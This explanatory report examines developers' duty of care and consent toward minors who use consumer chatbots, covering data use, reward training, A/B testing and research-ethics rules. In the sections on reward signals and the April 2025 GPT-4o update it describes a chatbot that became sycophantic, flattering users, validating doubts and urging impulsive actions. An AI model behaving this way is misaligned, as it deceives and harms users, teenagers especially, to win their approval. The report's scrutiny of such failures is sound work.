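# Developers' duty of care and consent when minors use consumer AI chatbots

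## What are duty of care and consent, and which minors use chatbots?

AI chatbots are programs that reply to people in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge quantities of text and use them to compose answers. Developers are the companies that train, configure and run the chatbots. They release chatbots to the public, watch how people use them and change them in response. Many users are minors, meaning people under 18, and researchers still know little about how chatbots affect them psychologically. This has started an argument over whether these minors are in effect taking part in an experiment, whether anyone can consent to it for them, and what developers owe them in the meantime.

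In an ordinary case, a 14-year-old uses her chatbot account for homework and, some evenings, to talk about trouble with her friends. One night the developer replaces the model behind it for all users, because a sample of other users responded well to the new version. Nobody tells her. The next day the chatbot is a little warmer and asks her more questions. She may like the change or not notice it.

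The change raises three questions: whether the girl or a parent agreed to it, what the company owed her when making it, and who is responsible if the new version harms her. These questions can have different answers, though people tend to treat them as one. A company may have valid consent and still be careless, or take great care without anyone's consent. It may also be careless without causing harm, in which case people could criticise it but would probably have no grounds to sue.

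### Consent, parental permission and assent

Informed consent is voluntary agreement by someone who understands a proposal and its risks and can refuse it. The idea comes from medicine and research on human beings. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement by a US national commission, still underlies American research ethics. It divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must also let people withdraw later without penalty.

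In the example, information means that the company tells the girl that the model will change, how it will change, and what might go wrong. Understanding means that she grasps this, not just that she had the chance to read it. Voluntariness means that she can say no without pressure, which gets harder if her class uses the chatbot or her teacher sets work on it. Freedom to withdraw means that she can leave the test, or go back to the old version, without losing anything else.

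Minors have some idea of what happens to their conversations. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and media, surveyed American 9- to 17-year-olds for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The survey found that 71% correctly answered that chatbots might use what people tell them to train or improve the AI, though only 24% were definite about it. Minors can also know that chatbots learn from users without knowing that a company is about to change the one they confide in.

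Under research ethics, children generally cannot give consent alone. Researchers need a parent's permission and also the child's assent, meaning the child's own agreement. US rules for federally supported research define assent as affirmative agreement, so merely failing to object does not count. By that standard, the girl does not assent to the new model by continuing to chat.

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) describes how the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, applied these requirements when it asked teenagers whether they use chatbots. An outside ethics board gave the plan a full review because of the risks of surveying minors. Pew's contractor then asked parents for permission to contact their teenager, which 449 eligible parents did not give. Another 112 teenagers never started the questionnaire, and 45 stopped partway. These safeguards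 protected teenagers from little worse than awkward questions. In the overnight model change, nobody asks the parent, the girl has nothing to decline, and no outside board reviews the plan. People dispute whether a product update should be compared with a study, since shops and websites change what they offer all the time without asking.

### Duty of care

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing foreseeable harm to others. Morally, it doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, so a driver owes care to pedestrians she has never met. The duty is stronger when the party that owes it has more power over the other and knows more about the danger, and when the other party is less able to protect itself. All three factors are relevant to a company that can change, overnight, a chatbot that a child confides in.

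A duty of care is the first of four elements that a claimant must prove in negligence, the part of civil law that deals with harm caused by carelessness.

- Duty: the defendant owed care to this claimant, or to people in her position. A contract is not necessary. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) Britain's highest court held that a manufacturer could owe care to a woman who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer, although a friend had bought the bottle.
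- Breach: the defendant did less than a reasonable company in its place would have done. In the girl's case the argument might be over whether the developer tried the new version on conversations like hers before releasing it.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it is not too remote a consequence of it.
- Damage: the claimant suffered an actual injury of a kind that the law compensates. A risk that came to nothing is usually not enough.

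Consent does not remove the duty of care. A patient who agrees to an operation has not agreed to careless surgery, although courts sometimes reduce or refuse compensation to people who knowingly accepted a risk. So even a perfect consent form would not settle most of what a developer owes the girl, and the lack of one would not by itself make the developer negligent.

### Two kinds of chatbot

What a developer can foresee depends partly on what it sells. Developers sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for many tasks. They market companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support.

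Teenagers' use of general-purpose and companion chatbots overlaps. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same Pew survey that 16% of US teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only 9% used Character.AI, the one companion product on Pew's list, so at least some teenagers probably confide in products that most people think of as homework and search tools. To keep ChatGPT from acting as a companion, OpenAI launched a teen mode for it in August 2026, with a written standard that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment from that autumn, testers ran some 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and concluded that ChatGPT "still talks like a friend when teens treat it like a person".

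*AI Chatbots* (2026), a staff study for JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, concludes that the distinction is not meaningful for policy because the risks come from the underlying language model and from design features that both kinds share. That seems right about the risks, but it may go too far about responsibility, since a company that advertises a chatbot as a girlfriend should expect a lonely 15-year-old to treat it as one.

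### Minimum ages

OpenAI sets the minimum age for ChatGPT at 13. Its *Europe Terms of Use* set a higher minimum wherever national law sets a higher age for consenting to the service. They also require anyone under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission and to ask them to read the terms together. The 14-year-old may therefore have her account if a parent agreed, and the terms leave it to her to get that agreement. Whether such terms bind a minor at all is a separate legal question. The company does not routinely check ages. Youth AI Safety Institute testers opened accounts as 13- to 17-year-olds and as 19-year-olds by typing in an age, and ChatGPT never required proof.

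Other developers have set different age limits, and some have changed them. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a study by the British online-safety charity Internet Matters, tested Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI in mid-2025, when both accepted users from 13. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s that November. In 2025, Google began letting children under 13 use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts. Anthropic's terms at the time required Claude users to be at least 18, but 3% of the teenagers in Pew's survey that autumn said they used it.

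### How many minors use chatbots

Most minors in the countries with good surveys use some form of AI, but the figures depend heavily on what the survey asks. Pew asked 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025 whether they "ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children in March 2026 and asked how often they "use or interact with any type of AI", after showing them a definition that included search-engine summaries, image generators and writing assistants. It then asked which types they had ever used. EU Kids Online (2026), a research network, gave 25,592 European children a list of purposes during 2025 and asked which ones they had used generative AI for in the past month. Generative AI includes chatbots and tools that make pictures or music. The figures for Britain come from Internet Matters and from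 *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), by the media regulator Ofcom.

| Survey | Ages and place | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faverio and Sidoti | 13–17, US | Ever uses an AI chatbot | 64% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17, US | Uses or interacts with any type of AI | 86% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17, US | Has ever used an AI chatbot | 67% |
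| EU Kids Online | 9–16, 17 European countries | Used generative AI in the past month | 72% |
| Internet Matters | 9–17, UK | Uses AI chatbots | 64% |
| Ofcom | 8–17, UK | Uses AI | 56% |

The two Common Sense Media figures come from the same children in the same week. The higher one is largely due to the 75% who had seen an AI summary at the top of their search results, which can happen without choosing to use AI. The 67% figure is the better one for questions about chatbots, though it includes children who tried one only once. But of the two British figures, the lower one comes from the broader question, asked a year later, so small differences between surveys probably reflect samples and ages more than any trend.

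EU Kids Online also found large differences between national averages, with 40% in Ireland, 47% in Spain and 94% in Austria. The Czech figure is 100% in every age group, which looks like an artefact. Much of the variation between countries comes from the youngest children. In a fuller release covering 10- to 16-year-olds in 19 countries, EU Kids Online (2026) reported that around two-thirds regularly used AI tools.

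Chatbot use rises with age but starts well below 13. Common Sense Media found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot. Some will have given a false age. Others may not have needed to, because ChatGPT works without an account. Children may also not have needed to on devices provided by others. Among AI users aged 9 to 12, 47% use AI on a school device and 37% on a shared family device. Among the teenagers Pew surveyed, about three in ten used a chatbot every day, and 59% used ChatGPT, more than twice the share for any other chatbot.

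Some parents do not know that their teenager uses chatbots. McClain and colleagues report that about half of the parents in Pew's survey said their teenager used them, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. A parent who does not know about an account has not given permission for it, even if the terms require it.

### Why minors may differ from adults

Minors need separate treatment because a 14-year-old is not in the same position as an adult user. The JCOTS staff found documented emotional harm among both minors and adults, but only limited scientific evidence about minors. The case for treating minors differently is based mostly on what psychologists know about development in general.

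Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker argue in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 viewpoint article in *JAMA Pediatrics*, that teenagers have weaker impulse control and critical thinking than adults. They expect this to make an always-available, always-supportive chatbot harder for teenagers to stop using. Teenagers also have a strong drive to attach to peers and to belong, and a chatbot that tells them it understands them plays on this drive.

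Children are also more inclined to treat a chatbot as a person. Radesky and colleagues cite a 2021 study of 6- to 10-year-olds in which 65% believed that an AI assistant can be a friend, 46% that it can think and 41% that they could trust it with a secret. The study is suggestive about small children but weak evidence about teenagers, because its subjects were far younger than 14 and it concerned a voice assistant that conversed much less well than any current chatbot. In the Internet Matters survey, 35% of 9- to 17-year-old chatbot users said that chatting with one feels like talking to a friend, as did 50% of those with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help. Adults were not asked this question, so the survey cannot show how much of this is due to age.

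The remaining reason is the gap in power between minors and the people who design and control the technology. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, classes everyone under 18 as an at-risk user, partly because their circumstances widen this gap. Minors often do not choose the chatbot they use. Katarina, a 15-year-old in Serbia, told the EU Kids Online interviewers that My AI had appeared in her Snapchat app after an update: "It was kind of weird. I don't know who I'm writing to." Other interviewees described teachers who set work to do with ChatGPT.

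Minors often don't report bad experiences with chatbots. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of chatbot users said that a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Of those, 33% told a trusted adult and 53% did not. Nomisha Kurian, the Cambridge researcher whose study of reported incidents is described in the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'*, warns against relying on young children to report bad experiences afterwards. A developer that changes its model and then waits for complaints will hear about only some of the problems, and may wrongly conclude that users approve of the change.

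## How do developers use people's conversations to refine chatbots?

The overnight change to the 14-year-old's chatbot is one turn of a cycle that developers repeat many times. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year. Meta took the model behind its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 generations, which it describes in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026). The details differ between companies, but the cycle runs roughly like this:

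1. The developer stores conversations, and people read some of them.
2. Some conversations go into the data that will train the next model.
3. Users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, become a reward signal, meaning a score that training uses to make some replies more likely and others less.
4. Staff test a candidate model offline, on prepared questions with no users involved.
5. A small share of users get the candidate in an A/B test, which compares how randomly chosen groups behave with different versions of a product.
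6. Managers decide whether to release it to everyone.
7. Staff watch what happens, and the new conversations feed the next round.

A developer can also change a chatbot in hours, without retraining the model, by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

### Storage and human review

Whatever the girl types goes to the developer's servers and stays there for a period the developer sets. The best outside evidence of what happens to it comes from two audits. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policies and help pages from six US developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. In February 2026, Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies, help pages and on-screen settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI) and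 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Both audits cover what companies tell their users, which may differ from what the companies do. Christakis also deliberately left minors out, so his findings describe the service adults get.

King and colleagues classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose 3 or 36. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days if not. Users can delete a conversation sooner, but this does not always remove every copy. Once a reviewer at Google has read a chat, the company detaches it from the user's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

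All five companies in Christakis's audit reserve the right to have people read conversations, for purposes such as investigating abuse and improving the model. Only Google prominently warned Gemini users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google and Anthropic remove the link to the user's account before review, but a teenager's description of a quarrel at school can still identify her without her name. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters themselves identified at least one user.

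The girl can see and delete her chat history, but she usually can't find out whether anyone has read a particular chat. Opting out of training does not prevent safety review, some of which is for her protection. If her account is linked to a parent's, trained reviewers check serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before the parent gets an alert, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

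### Training data and opt-outs

All six developers in the Stanford audit appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice inside the chatbot. Anthropic was the last to adopt this default, in September 2025. Developers usually leave business customers' chats out of training unless the customer opts in.

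Users give up more to opt out at some companies than at others. ChatGPT users can switch off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" and keep their chat history. Gemini users have to turn off "Keep Activity", which also stops Google from saving their chats for them to return to. At least two of the six developers appeared to offer no opt-out, as King told a congressional subcommittee in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (2025). Where an opt-out exists, it applies to new conversations and can't reliably remove the influence of old ones from a model already trained on them.

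OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that the company may train on an entire conversation if the user gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. If a girl who has opted out tells ChatGPT about her parents' divorce over forty messages and then gives one kind reply a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on all forty. Christakis found the same rule at xAI and recommends that companies drop it or at least show an unavoidable notice before applying it.

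Developers differ in how they handle minors' chats, and most of the public information dates from 2025. The entries below on OpenAI come from its current help pages, and those on other companies come from King and colleagues.

| Developer | Training on minors' chats | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default from age 13; a parent with a linked account can switch it off | October 2026 |
| Google | From age 13, only if the teenager opts in | 2025 |
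| Microsoft | None on signed-in users under 18 | 2025 |
| Meta | Accepts users from 13 and states no separate rule, so probably on by default | 2025 |
| Amazon | Accepts users from 13 and states no separate rule, so probably on by default | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Accepts no users under 18, but did not verify age at sign-up | 2025 |

King and colleagues report that four of the six companies apparently train on children's chats. The four include Google, which asks teenagers first, and companies that apparently don't. Microsoft's and Anthropic's rules protect only users the company recognises as minors, so they don't cover a 14-year-old who signs up as an adult. Neither audit establishes what xAI or Character.AI does with minors' chats.

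A teenager whose OpenAI account is linked to a parent's cannot change the training setting. If the parent leaves it on, she has to unlink the accounts to change it, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. OpenAI may also train on a conversation that a user rates with a thumbs up or down, even when training is switched off. The company states no exception for teenagers whose parents switched it off, so a child's click may override a parent's decision. Training is on by default, which raises the question of whether leaving it on counts as valid consent.

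### How approval becomes a reward

Developers can train a chatbot on conversations by having it copy good examples. They can also train it with a reward signal, through which users' preferences can change the chatbot's character. The developer has the model write replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, which reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written standard for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

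Suppose a 15-year-old writes that she got a poor mark because her teacher is jealous of her talent, and asks if she should complain to the head. A candid reply sympathises, but adds that the teacher's comments point to two real gaps in the essay. A flattering reply tells her that the essay is brilliant and the teacher feels threatened. Give each reply a quality score and an approval score, the second being the estimated chance of a thumbs-up. If approval has weight *w*, the total reward is

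(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

All the numbers here are invented.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Approval | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total reward when *w* = 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Total reward when *w* = 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Total reward when *w* = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The flattering reply outranks the candid one once *w* passes one third. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if both scores are right, because the girl really would be more likely to click on the flattery. Testing changes one at a time can also miss the problem. If two teams each propose adding 0.2 to the weight on approval, the candid reply still ranks first under either change alone and falls behind only when the developer combines them.

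The user sees thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and sometimes two replies side by side with a request to choose one. She can ignore both, but she can't opt out of the effect of other people's feedback, which developers use to train how the next model will respond to her.

Some developers don't need clicks. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot platform, derived labels automatically from the way users interacted with the chatbot. The company trained a second model on those labels to score replies. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the system discarded the low-scoring ones before the user saw anything.

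### Tests and the release decision

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it in several ways. Offline evaluations measure its personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in early 2025 they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check".

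The last step is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because users are assigned at random, the test is good evidence of cause and effect. If the group with the new model comes back more often, the new model is probably the reason. But the test can only detect what the company measures during the days it runs. It also averages over everyone in the group, so if most users like the new version a little more and a few lonely teenagers start staying up late to use it, both changes can show up as a rise in use.

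OpenAI describes these tests without mentioning any notice to the people in them or any way to decline. A user might notice that the chatbot sounds different. Opting out of training may not keep her out of the tests, because the opt-out covers what the company learns from her conversations, not which version of the model she gets. The notice the company would owe her depends partly on whether such a test counts as research on human subjects.

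### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this process going wrong is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of truth or their own interests. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, which is unusually frank for a company document. The rest comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

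The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

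The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. OpenAI reports only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many versions and put a handful into A/B tests, where one later called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, so the test seems to have measured return visits as well as liking.

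Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and its launch checks did not include an evaluation for it, although its Model Spec already told the model not to be sycophantic. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel specifically about sycophancy before the launch. If the employees are right, the company had identified the specific danger and launched the model anyway, which is harder to excuse than failing to interpret a vague unease.

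Managers chose the numbers over the testers' impressions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once about ChatGPT's absurd flattery, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the chatbot had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

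The rollback may not have removed the problem. OpenAI made the late-March version the default again and described it as more balanced. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version was one of them. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating.

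OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.
- It would sometimes run an "alpha" phase before release, for users who opt in to testing.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
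- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The company had not proactively announced the April update because it expected people to find the change fairly subtle.

The opt-in phase comes closest to asking people first, but OpenAI planned it only for "some cases". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) found that by the end of July the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The four former US government technologists who wrote the brief also asked how OpenAI had informed the people who received the faulty replies.

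Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* investigation states whether minors were in the A/B test. They probably were, unless OpenAI deliberately left them out. The company was still planning age verification in late 2025, so it could have excluded only minors who had given their true age. At launch, the update went to users generally, so minors who used ChatGPT that weekend would have received it whether or not they had been in the test.

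### Engagement, satisfaction and benefit

The April test came out well because people liked the model and returned to it, but neither fact shows that it did them good. Engagement is how much people use a product, satisfaction is how much they like it, and benefit is whether it leaves them better off. All three often occur together, as when a chatbot explains algebra well, but someone who is lonely, upset or unable to stop can use a chatbot heavily, or like it, without being better off.

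Developers can raise engagement if they aim for it. Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users and found that Chai's scoring system lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%. The system chose among replies from GPT-J, a small model even in 2023. Meta also raised engagement, with far better models and on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how the company trained reward models to estimate engagement and ran seven-day A/B tests between July 2024 and April 2025. Seven of the eight newly deployed models increased engagement, the best of them by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The headline results at both companies concern how much people used the chatbots, and a seven-day test could not have detected a dependence that takes months to develop.

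In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects the comparison with products built to hold attention, saying it cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return rates rise both when someone comes back each day to check her French and when a boy comes back each night because he has stopped talking to his friends, but they are a fair sign of usefulness only in the first case.

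King told Congress that general-purpose chatbots "are designed to maximize consumer engagement". The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. The company withdrew a version that had won its A/B test, and it released GPT-5, which was less validating and drew complaints from users who found it cold. But commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, and customers can now choose its personality.

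In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may chat more. But it is another reason for companies not to assume that rising usage means their users are doing well.

After the April episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch flattery that people tire of within a week, but not flattery they keep enjoying. A teenager may be content for months with a chatbot that agrees with her about everyone she has fallen out with. To measure whether the chatbot benefits her, a developer would need information from outside the chat, such as how she is sleeping or whether she still sees her friends. Collecting that information from minors also raises privacy problems.

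### What developers learn after release

Developers have a serious argument that they need to learn from real use to find and fix their chatbots' faults. OpenAI says it can't predict every problem and that subtle changes in tone may become apparent only when many people talk to a model about their own lives. It had not appreciated how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A laboratory test written in 2024 might well have missed that. Refinement also improves how well chatbots follow instructions, as well as engagement. Over the generations that *CharacterFlywheel* covers, the rate at which Meta's chatbots violated their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, which matters if the instructions include limits on what a character may say to a child.

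The April update supports this argument less than it first appears to. Users exposed the fault within two days, but a laboratory test could probably have found it too. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note, and OpenAI's own testers had sensed the problem without such a test.

Companies also learn from real use only what they look for. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The complaints that led to the rollback came from vocal users who found the flattery ridiculous, while users who believed it had no reason to complain. OpenAI has since started searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. When it analysed a sample of conversations after releasing GPT-5, it found that 0.15%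 of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no breakdown by age.

The argument for real-world learning also leaves open whose use a developer should learn from first. A company could begin with adult volunteers, as in OpenAI's alpha phase, and include minors only after finding the obvious faults. But faults specific to teenagers would then appear late, unless the company tested for them separately. OpenAI has begun some of this testing. When it launched its teen mode, it added evaluations for under-18s to its models' safety reports. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content among the subjects covered. It doesn't mention sycophancy or emotional reliance, the two problems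 most likely to look like success in an A/B test.

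## Are chatbot users research subjects?

People who call young chatbot users "unwitting subjects" of an experiment may mean research on human beings of the kind that ethics boards regulate, a randomised product test such as an A/B test, or simply the release of a technology whose effects nobody yet knows. Developers run many product tests and release chatbots whose effects on minors are uncertain, but they only occasionally carry out anything that resembles academic research. The best-known protections for research subjects cover little of this activity.

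### Whom the Common Rule covers

The main US rules on research with people are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted the same text. Whether they protect a chatbot user depends on who runs the study, its purpose and what it involves for the user.

According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. It normally does not cover a developer that tests its own product with its own money. It can apply if the developer works with a university, since some universities have promised to follow it in all their research, regardless of funding. The rule also leaves stricter state laws in force, and Maryland has extended the federal standard to research on people in the state, regardless of who funds it.

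The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An A/B test is systematic, but its designers usually want to know which version to release, not whether the result holds elsewhere. The distinction is thin, because a finding that warmer replies bring lonely teenagers back more often is knowledge about lonely teenagers, even if the company never shares it. Meta and Chai Research have both published results from tests on their users. Publication doesn't turn a product test into research, because the definition depends on what the test was designed to do, but it makes it harder for a company to argue that it was only choosing between two versions.

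Under the rule, a human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains and analyses information through an intervention or interaction. Interventions include manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, such as by giving one group a warmer chatbot. Someone can also become a subject without any intervention if investigators use private information that they can readily trace to her, which could include stored chats.

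If the overnight change to the 14-year-old's chatbot had been part of covered research, she would probably have been a human subject. Her legal position depends mostly on who funds the test and why, and very little on what the test does to her.

### The rules for children, applied to a warmer chatbot

Subpart D of the HHS regulations adds protections for children, whom it defines as people below the legal age for consenting to the procedures in the research. It is narrower than the Common Rule as a whole and applies to research that HHS conducts or supports, according to the June 2026 text on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Before such a study begins, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research ethics, must place it in one of four categories, which HHS sets out as follows.

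| Risk to the child | Further conditions | Whose agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal | None specific to this category | The child; one parent can be enough |
| More than minimal, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives | The child; one parent can be enough |
| Slightly more than minimal, with no direct benefit | The experience is similar to ones the child already has or expects, and the study should yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | The child and normally both parents |
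| Anything else | The study could help with a serious problem affecting children, and the HHS Secretary approves it after expert advice and public comment | The child and normally both parents |

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a warmer persona would keep 15-year-olds coming back. It gives 5,000 of them a version that says it missed them and asks how they are feeling, while another 5,000 keep the existing version. After four weeks, the developer compares return visits and thumbs-up ratings. Nobody tells the teenagers or their parents about the test. Suppose also that HHS funds part of the work, so Subpart D applies.

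The test breaks the rules because no review board has approved it. It also lacks the required agreement from teenagers and their parents. The teenagers have not assented just by continuing to chat, and a parent who allowed an account has not given permission for this study. The developer cannot use the Common Rule's exemption for harmless behavioural experiments either, because HHS does not allow it for research with children.

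The risk category is harder to settle. Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A month with a friendlier chatbot is probably within that limit for most of the 5,000. It may exceed the limit for a girl who is depressed and has stopped seeing her friends, and the developer has not checked how many such teenagers are in the group. The standard is also somewhat circular, because the risks of confiding in chatbots become more ordinary as more teenagers do it. A company could therefore make a risk "minimal" by releasing the product widely enough. A US Institute of Medicine committee recommended in 2004 that boards judge minimal risk by the normal experiences of average, healthy children. This keeps a board from accepting a risk to an endangered child because she already faces similar risks, but it helps less when the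 average child also confides in chatbots.

If the board decided that the risk was more than minimal, the developer would need to show a prospect of direct benefit, which might include comfort. But the board would have to compare the warmer persona with the alternatives, including the existing one, and a plan to count return visits would give the board no reason to expect that teenagers would be better off. The test would not qualify under the category for research without direct benefit either, because it is not about any disorder or condition that these teenagers have, so only the Secretary could then approve it.

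The developer's best reply is to ask for a waiver, since a board can dispense with consent, permission and assent in some studies. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, give the four conditions from the 2009 version of the rule:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
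- the researchers could not practicably do the study without it;
- the subjects receive further information afterwards, where appropriate.

The developer might reasonably object that teenagers who knew about the test would behave differently, but it could ask for volunteers to try "different conversation styles" and explain the details later. Researchers have already run chatbot trials with participants' consent, so the claim that seeking consent would make the study impracticable looks weak.

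A better version of the test could study warmer chatbots with minors and still follow the rules. The developer would try the persona on adults first, screen out teenagers in distress, measure sleep and contact with friends, and decide in advance when to stop the test. It would also ask each teenager and a parent for consent. This would be slower, and the volunteers would differ from ordinary users, so the results would apply less well to those users.

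### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The Common Rule's limits became a public controversy in 2014 over an experiment in which Facebook had changed which of their friends' posts 689,003 people saw. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. They published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, whose editor-in-chief soon attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014).

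The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 on the News Feed, the page where users see their friends' posts. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. The feed then left out some positive posts for one group of users and some negative posts for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user. Users could still find the posts on their friends' own pages. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

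The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts, which totaled about 122 million words. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and about four more negative words per ten thousand. People who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words and fewer negative ones, by similar amounts. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

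Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect this small mattered, because at Facebook's scale it would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The result is stronger evidence about what people wrote than about how they felt, since someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back good news out of tact. The average also doesn't show how the week-long experiment affected users who were already depressed, who would be an ethics board's main concern.

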